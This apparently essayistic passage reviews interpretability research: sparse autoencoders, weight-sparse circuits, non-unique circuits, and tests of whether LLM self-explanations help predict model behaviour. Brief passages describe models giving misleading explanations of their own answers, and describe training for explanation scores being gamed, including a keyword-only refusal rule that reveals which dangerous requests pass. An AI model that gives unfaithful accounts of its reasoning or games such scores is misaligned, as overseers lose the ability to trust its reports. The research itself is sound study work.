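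Testing a map on new cases is easier to justify, because anyone who had found the model's method for completing these sentences should be able to follow it with unfamiliar names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Their maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new cases are. Researchers can also try the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it scores 100% on both, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

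For the applicant, the best limit on translation is that she must be able to do it herself. For the student who can reason only with weighted sums, someone could translate the network's two inputs into one concept, "single-earner couple", and she could then follow the rule easily. This translation does most of the reasoning for her, but it is still a good explanation if she can tell which couples have one earner. If she has to ask the network each time, she has learned only to repeat its answers. Marconato and colleagues require that the user can follow how each concept affects the model, which has the same purpose, and they note that existing work on causal abstraction doesn't include this requirement.

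This limit comes from the user, so the relational account gives a reason for it, and it varies from one user to another. It doesn't suit an engineer who wants to know whether a network uses a concept at all, because the network may use it in a form no person could follow. She needs a limit based on how networks store information, but researchers usually find that out by fitting maps like these, which already assume an answer.

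## Circuits and features in neural networks: structure found or structure imposed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks store and use information. Its researchers look for features, which are concepts that a network represents in its activations, and circuits, which are small groups of connected components that carry out a task together. They talk of "finding" circuits and "reverse-engineering" algorithms. Those words make sense only if the structure is there before anyone looks, so these researchers seem to assume the intrinsic account.

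Features rarely correspond to single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts again, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

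h = max(0, Ax + b), x̂ = Dh + c.

Training adjusts A, b, c and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises having many active entries. Each position in h is a candidate feature. But the researcher chooses λ and the length of h, and so influences how many features there are and how many can be active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses this method already assumes that features are sparse and that a weighted sum can represent them.

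### A conjecture about networks and people

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, without reference to an observer, as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network, not the chatbot or other system built around it. An ontic explanation refers to real things in the network, so useful fictions like the applicant's rule of thumb don't qualify. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps.

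They also think each trained network has a single correct explanation for researchers to find. This "ur-explanation" describes the network's computations in terms of the structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so predicting the right outputs is not enough to make it faithful.

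Yet they call the best explanation "interpreter-relative". Which explanation is best depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, and on whether she wants to make a crude change to the network, guarantee its safety or satisfy her curiosity. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Their view is therefore mixed, since the thing to be explained is in the network but what counts as a good explanation depends on the interpreter.

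Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism concerns whether the two fit together. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge", within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form. They present the principle as a conjecture that the field depends on, and leave others to define the class of complexity.

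The principle combines a claim about networks with a claim about people. The first is that networks that generalise to new data contain structure, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate with compressibility, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce what the network does. The second is that people can understand that description. Either claim could be true without the other. A network might have memorised its answers, in which case even a very able reader would find nothing to compress. Or its algorithm might be short but incomprehensible, just as a zip file, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

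They express the second possibility with sets. If C_M contains the concepts a machine can use and C_H those a human understands, then C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that the human lacks. The human can learn some of these with effort or a good translation. The rest are "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to that person. The number of alien concepts depends on human minds as much as on the network, so examining the network alone could not establish Explanatory Optimism.

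### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

The claim about networks has some experimental support. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

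To measure a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task alone. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between components. They froze every other node at its average activation and required the remaining circuit to reach a loss of 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the circuit gives the right continuation a typical probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is its number of edges, the non-zero weights between its nodes, and a model's score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across the tasks.

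Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing the nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. Because the tasks, search method and researchers were the same for both models, the difference in size is good evidence that a model's structure affects how easily people can untangle it.

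The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Attention heads are components that copy information between positions in a text. At the end of the string, one head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the model writes a single or double mark.

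Researchers can use this kind of understanding to predict when a model will fail, as Gao and colleagues did with a circuit for closing lists. The model decides between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in its first 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), for an average of 0.2, while a flat list has one, for an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. By the relational measure, the circuit had reduced the researchers' uncertainty about counterfactual inputs, including inputs to models they had not analyzed.

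Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, though the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

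Two intrinsic measures conflict on that last improvement. Circuit size ranks the larger model higher, but Scorzato's measure, which ties interpretability to the shortest complete description, would probably rank it lower. A larger model has more positions where its non-zero weights could be, so specifying where they are takes more bits. By Gao and colleagues' approximation, locating a million non-zero weights takes about 27 million bits among 100 million positions and about 30 million among a billion. Someone who asks about one task at a time has reason to prefer circuit size, but that reason comes from her question rather than from the model.

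Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is a proxy that doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Knowing the task also helped a great deal. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports progress on this problem, finding that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models.

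### Scoring the label on a feature

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated method, originally for single neurons. A language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "words about the weather". A model then uses only the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of other passages. The description's score measures how well the predicted activity matches the real activity.

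Researchers now often use a cheaper version, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, call the automated interpretability score. A judge, again a language model, writes a description and then predicts which of M new passages will activate the feature. If y is 1 for passages that do and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the judge's prediction, the score is the share of correct predictions:

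score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ].

This number measures simulatability with a language model as the observer, though people report it as the interpretability of the autoencoder, as if it were a property like size. The number depends on the feature, the description, the passages and the judge, and a more capable judge could raise it while the network and the autoencoder stayed the same.

The score also measures only how well an observer can predict when a feature is active. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's score with how well its features steered what the model wrote, for example towards the topic of cake. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the autoencoder with the higher score was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers selected the features that steered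 best, the correlation disappeared. An observer who wants to control a model would therefore rank these autoencoders quite differently from one who wants to predict when its features are active.

### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high interpretability scores reflect anything a network has learned (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

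The researchers randomly selected 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model with 70 billion parameters describe them. The same model then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgements by the probability that the model rated a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

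A random network can't complete a sentence, so it is surprising that its features have such predictive labels. Two examples help to explain this, because both features seem to detect a particular piece of text regardless of its meaning. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the name Tony Stark. Its automatic label was about people or entities with authority over something. Another, in an untrained model, responded to "trainers". Its label began with people who train others, though in one of the passages the word referred to Asics shoes.

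A network can detect a word without training, because each occurrence of "Stark" enters it as the same list of numbers, and random weights still turn equal lists into similar activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input is already sparse, since most words are absent from most passages, and that random networks preserve this sparsity or even amplify it. They leave open whether preservation or amplification explains their results. In the control, the list of numbers varied between occurrences of the word, and the predictable features disappeared.

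The researchers could tell trained and random networks apart with a different measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features in those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it stayed lower. Some features of trained networks also combined high entropy with accurate labels, which is much better evidence of learned concepts than an accurate label alone.

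It would be wrong to conclude that autoencoders invent whatever they find. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this, and they cite earlier work in which trained networks did clearly better than untrained ones, on one-layer language models and on records of chess games. An earlier version of their paper, cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. On a relational account, both this title and the current one are defensible. The label for "Stark" does reduce an observer's uncertainty about when a component of a random network is active, but it doesn't explain how the network performs a task, because the network hasn't been trained to perform one. The regularity here seems to come mainly from the text, whereas in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps that succeeded with untrained networks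 were unrestricted enough to perform the task themselves.

### Many circuits in one small network

If a network has one ur-explanation, researchers' tests ought to single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned the bank's rule for couples, "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". An algorithm could compute this as "at least one partner works, and not both" or as "the first works and the second doesn't, or the reverse". They asked which algorithm the network uses and where in the network it runs.

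They first listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that gave the right answer on their own, with the rest of the network removed. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test of the kind described in the previous section. They found such groups for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different places.

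A single neuron can be read as several different logic gates, because its activation can take many values while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 if neither partner works, 0.9 if only the second does, 1.1 if only the first does and 2 if both do. If values above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron means "at least one partner works". With a cut-off of 1.0 it means "the first partner works", and with 1.5 it means "both work". Each reading is acceptable if the later neurons also make sense under it. The reader supplies the cut-off, since the network applies none and passes the number itself to the next layer.

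An observer who considered all 45,543 readings equally likely would have about 15.5 bits of uncertainty about the mechanism and none about the outputs. The readings probably differ less than their number suggests, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two algorithms for the couples rule are different, and both passed the tests.

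As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, at least up to four rules, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we cannot infer from the toy results which effect would be stronger.

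The problem appears to persist in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. Part of the reasoning is a counting argument. Thirty components have about a billion subsets. If the subsets' total outputs all lie between 0 and 1,000, and differences below 0.001 don't change the decision, there are only a million distinguishable totals, so on average about a thousand subsets share each one.

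Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. But a network can have several smallest circuits and still have only one smallest size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) calculates this size exactly for 30 small networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even. The smallest set of units that passes more than 90% of interchange tests has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These networks differ in a way that no test of their answers could reveal, and the difference doesn't depend on who measures it.

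The result does depend on how researchers measure it, because they have to choose the 90% figure and decide what to put in place of the activations they remove. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an earlier survey which concluded that a circuit's faithfulness scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. So the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found describes their two models under one reasonable procedure. A difference that large would probably appear under many other procedures, but a difference of one or two edges might not.

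Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any of several explanations may be good enough. Physicists, for example, get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that seem to describe different things. This view is reasonable for an engineer who tests her changes, but less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's network really relies on applicants' addresses, if one valid circuit includes the address and another does not.

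### Changing the interpreter

The researchers discussed so far changed the network or the method. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, proposes changing the interpreter. A good explanation has to be faithful, understandable to the interpreter and well communicated, and he argues that the field has concentrated on faithfulness. He suggests two forms of "concept enrichment", in which people use an AI's own representations to learn new concepts. In pre-explanation learning, as the name suggests, people learn the concepts before the explanation. The other, mechanistic Socratic explanation, presumably teaches them through dialogue.

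Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a related proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They want people and machines to share new words, some for human concepts that machines lack and some for machine concepts that people lack. They compare a model to a new colleague who gradually develops a common language with the team.

If such teaching works, a network will become more interpretable to someone while every weight stays the same, as the bank's program did when the applicant got her key. This counts against any account on which interpretability depends only on the weights. A defender of the intrinsic account can reply that the network was always *learnable* by people, and that the lessons only made use of this. But whether a network is learnable depends on who is learning and what help they have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle allows unlimited time, memory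 devices and "cognitive tools". If those tools include another AI that does the understanding, the principle becomes as easy to satisfy as a definition of interpretability that lets the user run a copy of the network. If they include only pencil and paper, the principle may well be false. Gao and colleagues themselves mention the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which no amount of teaching would overcome.

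Reynolds argues in a theoretical preprint that even a researcher with complete access to a network has to choose a question. On his account, each interpretability method settles some of the choices that an interpretation requires. A sparse autoencoder provides candidate terms for describing the network, and circuit analysis supplies the interventions and a candidate cause. Neither determines which question the researcher is asking or whether the evidence can answer it.

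He advises researchers to state the question before choosing a method. If the evidence doesn't settle the answer, they should report every answer it allows, or decline to answer. A researcher studying the network that learned the couples rule could say what it will decide about any couple, because all the readings agree on that. If she were asked whether the network first checks that at least one partner works, she would have to say that the tests allow both answers. A stricter test might exclude some of the readings, and Reynolds's argument doesn't rule out a test that would leave only one.

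## Language models explaining themselves: the gain in another model's predictions

An observer who can't trace a language model's circuits can ask the model for its reasons. If a bank's language model refuses a loan, it will explain the refusal in plain English. But it produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the refusal. One way to test the explanation is to change the application and see whether the explanation helps someone predict the new decision.

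### How the test developed

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran what they describe in *Evaluating Explainable AI* as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Each student made predictions before and after seeing explanations. Some tests used new inputs, and others used altered versions of inputs whose outputs the students already knew. The networks were wrong on half of the original inputs, so a student couldn't succeed by classifying the reviews herself.

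Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which approximates a network near one input with a short linear model, raised the students' accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Showing them a similar example raised their accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points. These results are a little uncertain, because Hase and Bansal report twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, but their ratings did not predict whether they got the altered input right.

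Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and the sandwich contains pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that turn out to be right. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. It had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. The study did not measure how well people predicted the answers without the explanations, so we can't tell from the 80% how much the explanations contributed.

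The reader's knowledge also affects precision. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that pigs can. A model that doesn't classify pigs as omnivores can answer that they can't without contradicting its explanation.

In a draft of *EIS II*, a post on interpretability for engineers, Casper defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps to predict or describe something novel about a system. Under this definition, noticing a gap in the training data counts as much as finding a circuit. The definition is relational because a fact can be novel only to someone who didn't already know it. By the time he published the post, Casper had stopped caring about any particular definition, because engineers can use whatever works.

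### The share of mistakes that an explanation removes

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined the counterfactual test with a comparison before and after the explanation, and replaced the human predictor with language models. A predictor gets a question, another model's answer to it and an altered question, and predicts the other model's answer to the altered question. It does this once without the other model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀, and the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

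NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 altered loan applications right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. This matches the drop in mistakes, which fell by 30%, from 30 to 21. When the task is to predict the other model, NSG is therefore 1 − δ, where δ is Dhurandhar and colleagues' ratio of errors.

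NSG can't exceed 1, but it has no fixed lower limit. A predictor whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% makes four times as many mistakes, so its NSG is −3.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They mostly paired real records that differed in at most two features, because altering inputs artificially can produce impossible records, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after forty. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models served as predictors.

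Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions on average, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average NSG was 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. On some tasks, some models' explanations made predictions worse. One Gemma model had an NSG of −30.4% on the moral dilemmas, which means that the predictors made about 30% more mistakes with its explanations than without them.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. The reason it gave was a principle of not intervening when the numbers on both sides are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the altered question wrong after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because the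 definition also covers cases where all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

### Different predictors, different gains

Mayne and colleagues report NSG as a result about the model that explains itself, but each of their main numbers is an average over five observers. An appendix gives each observer's predictive accuracy. The last column here is calculated from the first two columns of numbers.

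| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Qwen3-32B gained 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash only 4.8. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but they also removed a smaller share of their mistakes, so room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of it could come from the questions, since the appendix lists about 122,000 predictions for each of the first three predictors and about 20,000 for each of the other two.

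Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that did not occur. When a model's answer stayed the same on the altered question, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. An observer without this tendency would have had less to gain from the same explanations.

The five predictors largely agreed about which models explained themselves better, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The mixed view predicts this for observers as similar as five language models. One exception was that the smallest Qwen model's explanations helped the other four predictors but not GPT-5 mini.

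The ranking changed much more when Mayne and colleagues changed the information the predictors started with. In the main test, the smallest Qwen model had the lowest NSG of all 18 models. In another test, on the Qwen models alone, they compared predictors given both a model's original answer and its explanation with predictors given neither, and the smallest model produced the largest gain in its family. That model chose the same answer to almost every question in a data set, so a single answer could greatly help a predictor that had no information about it, while the explanation added little for a predictor that already had the answer. Jung and Nardelli's measure captures this dependence on prior knowledge.

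The result also depends on the questions. Qwen3-32B's explanations became less useful when the researchers allowed altered inputs to differ from the originals in more features.

### Swapping explanations between models

Any sensible discussion of a case might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time there, while Claude's mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. The models gave different answers to an altered version of the question, in which she had more education and had been in the job longer. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they had that model's own explanation,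 and wrong when they had the other model's.

On average, a model's own explanations raised NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the substitutes did. The answer was the same within each comparison, and no predictor came from the same family as the explaining model, so the difference suggests that the explanations carry information from the system itself. Some of the difference could come from reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma models, which don't do this, also had an advantage.

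The advantage is small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes, so the substitutes provided 88% of the benefit. For the other families, they provided between 91% and 95%. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that external methods of explanation can't replicate the advantage of a model's own explanations. I think that goes too far, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model whose answers the predictors had to predict. An outsider that had seen that model decide a thousand cases might explain its decisions better than the model could. The advantage also doesn't require a model to examine its own workings. The same learned associations could make GPT-5.2 both give weight to time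 in the job when it decides and mention it when it explains.

### A limit set by the model's inconsistency

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If it approves an application eight times in ten, an observer who knows this does best to predict approval every time. She will be right 80% of the time, and no explanation can raise her accuracy above that.

To find this limit for Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues had the model answer each altered question many times, then calculated the score of an imaginary predictor that always chose the model's most common answer. This predictor's NSG was 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. The real predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them, while the limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. For the largest Gemma model, the limit was 91.0% and the measured NSG was 34.9%. The models'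 inconsistency therefore explains only a minority of the predictors' remaining mistakes.

The limit on accuracy is as close to an intrinsic property as anything in these experiments. It depends on the model and the questions, but it is the same whether the observer is a student, a regulator or Gemini 3 Flash. When the limit is expressed as an NSG, it again depends on how much the observer knew at the start.

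An explanation can also correctly report inconsistency without improving the score. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, an observer needed to know it, but the predictors had to name a single answer. A score based on probabilities, like the entropy measures in earlier sections, would reward a predictor for lowering its certainty from 90% to 50%.

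### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Researchers use language models as predictors mainly because tests with people are expensive, and some evidence suggests that substitutes can work. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared algorithmic predictors with people, partly using Hase and Bansal's results, and found that the algorithms did relatively well with explanations that had helped people. But a language model, unlike a person, may also predict another model well by answering the question itself and assuming that a similar model would agree. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass explanations.

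Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both kinds of observer. Their 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw explanations, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That is an NSG of about 5%. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

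Hong and Roth's language-model judges gained much more from explanations by GPT-4 and two other models. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess when they thought the answer impossible to infer, so part of these gains may have come from guessing more often. The judges were also poor substitutes for the human participants. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But their participants had to pass a qualifying test and then judge what an explanation logically implied, which probably made their answers more alike.

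The participants' comments help show why the explanations helped them so little. Explanations worked when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. If the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, participants had no rule to apply. A persuasive detail could also make them abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, but it did not.

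Given these results, the figures from Mayne and colleagues may not show how well people would understand the models. Mayne and colleagues tested no people, and Hong and Roth's participants and judges learned very different amounts from similar explanations. However, the two studies used different questions and models, so they don't show that people would have gained only 5% on the medical and income data.

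### The same evidence in different words

Hong and Roth went on to compare models' explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026). Their predictor, GPT-5 mini, got a passage, a question about it and another model's answer, and had to predict the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. For the model Llama-3-8B, these were the changes in the share of exactly correct predictions:

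| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 |
| The model's short justification after answering | +3.2 |
| A language model's fluent rewriting of the selected evidence | +1.7 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 |

The predictor already had the whole passage, so none of these explanations added anything new about the text. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without the other model's reasoning, the predictor expected that model to give a date. With the reasoning, which included the mismatch, the predictor correctly expected no answer. A more careful reader would have noticed the mismatch unaided, so much of the benefit here was usable information, in Xu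 and colleagues' sense, for a reader who had missed something.

Much of this benefit also transferred between models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. As in the experiment with swapped explanations, the reasoning helped more in predicting the model that produced it, but most of the gain came from information about the task.

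By contrast, Mayne and colleagues had found that, for the Qwen models, explanations of about 135 words helped predictors more than the 722 words of reasoning behind the answers. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Reasoning about a passage can bring out facts that also settle the second question, while a predictor with a table of patient data already has all the facts and needs to know which of them mattered to the model. The passages required short answers and the tables a choice between two. Results for open-ended behaviour, described in the next section, are less encouraging.

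### Training models to be predictable

*Self-CTRL* (2026) and Mayne and colleagues both suggest using such scores in training, by rewarding a model when its explanation helps a predictor. The choice of predictor would then affect the model itself. A model trained with Qwen3-32B as the predictor could earn rewards just by correcting Qwen's tendency to predict too many changes, which wouldn't help a person who doesn't share that tendency.

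If training can also change the model's behaviour, it can raise the score by making the model simpler. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The model's explanation of itself would be short, true and useful to almost any observer, including one who wanted to know which dangerous requests the model would accept.

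## Tools that read a model's activations: one explanation, different observers

An observer who doesn't trust a language model's account of itself can examine its activations instead, and several tools now turn these into words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help an observer predict what a model will do. The researchers took most of their questions from real chatbot conversations and looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted.

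### From an odd answer to a tested cause

In one example, a short function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9 in its replies to the user.

Karvonen and colleagues found this mistake with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It ran Gemma 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers, picked out unexpected behaviour and wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting it. Opus then edited the prompt, ran Gemma another 30 times and compared how often the behaviour appeared. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers with the original parameter names, but in 1 of 30 after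 Opus renamed max and min to a and b. A judge model then scored how well the experiments supported Opus's explanation.

Further edits narrowed the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time. Renaming only min to "offset" reduced it to about 7%, so the word "max" alone was not enough. Removing all the surrounding code made little difference, and the error rate was still 73% with a comment explaining what the parameters did. A human reader might guess that the names were misleading, but probably not that the comment would help so little.

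The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the rest. The false claims are plausible because Opus had considered them worth testing. The labels come from running the model, so they don't depend on whether Opus's explanation was right.

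### Three tools and no improvement

The observer in the main test was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could first call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text. A sparse autoencoder (see the section on circuits) lists active features with their automatically generated labels. The tools could read Gemma's activations but not change them, because an observer able to change them could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

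The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma and gives the probability that a predictor rated a true claim above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
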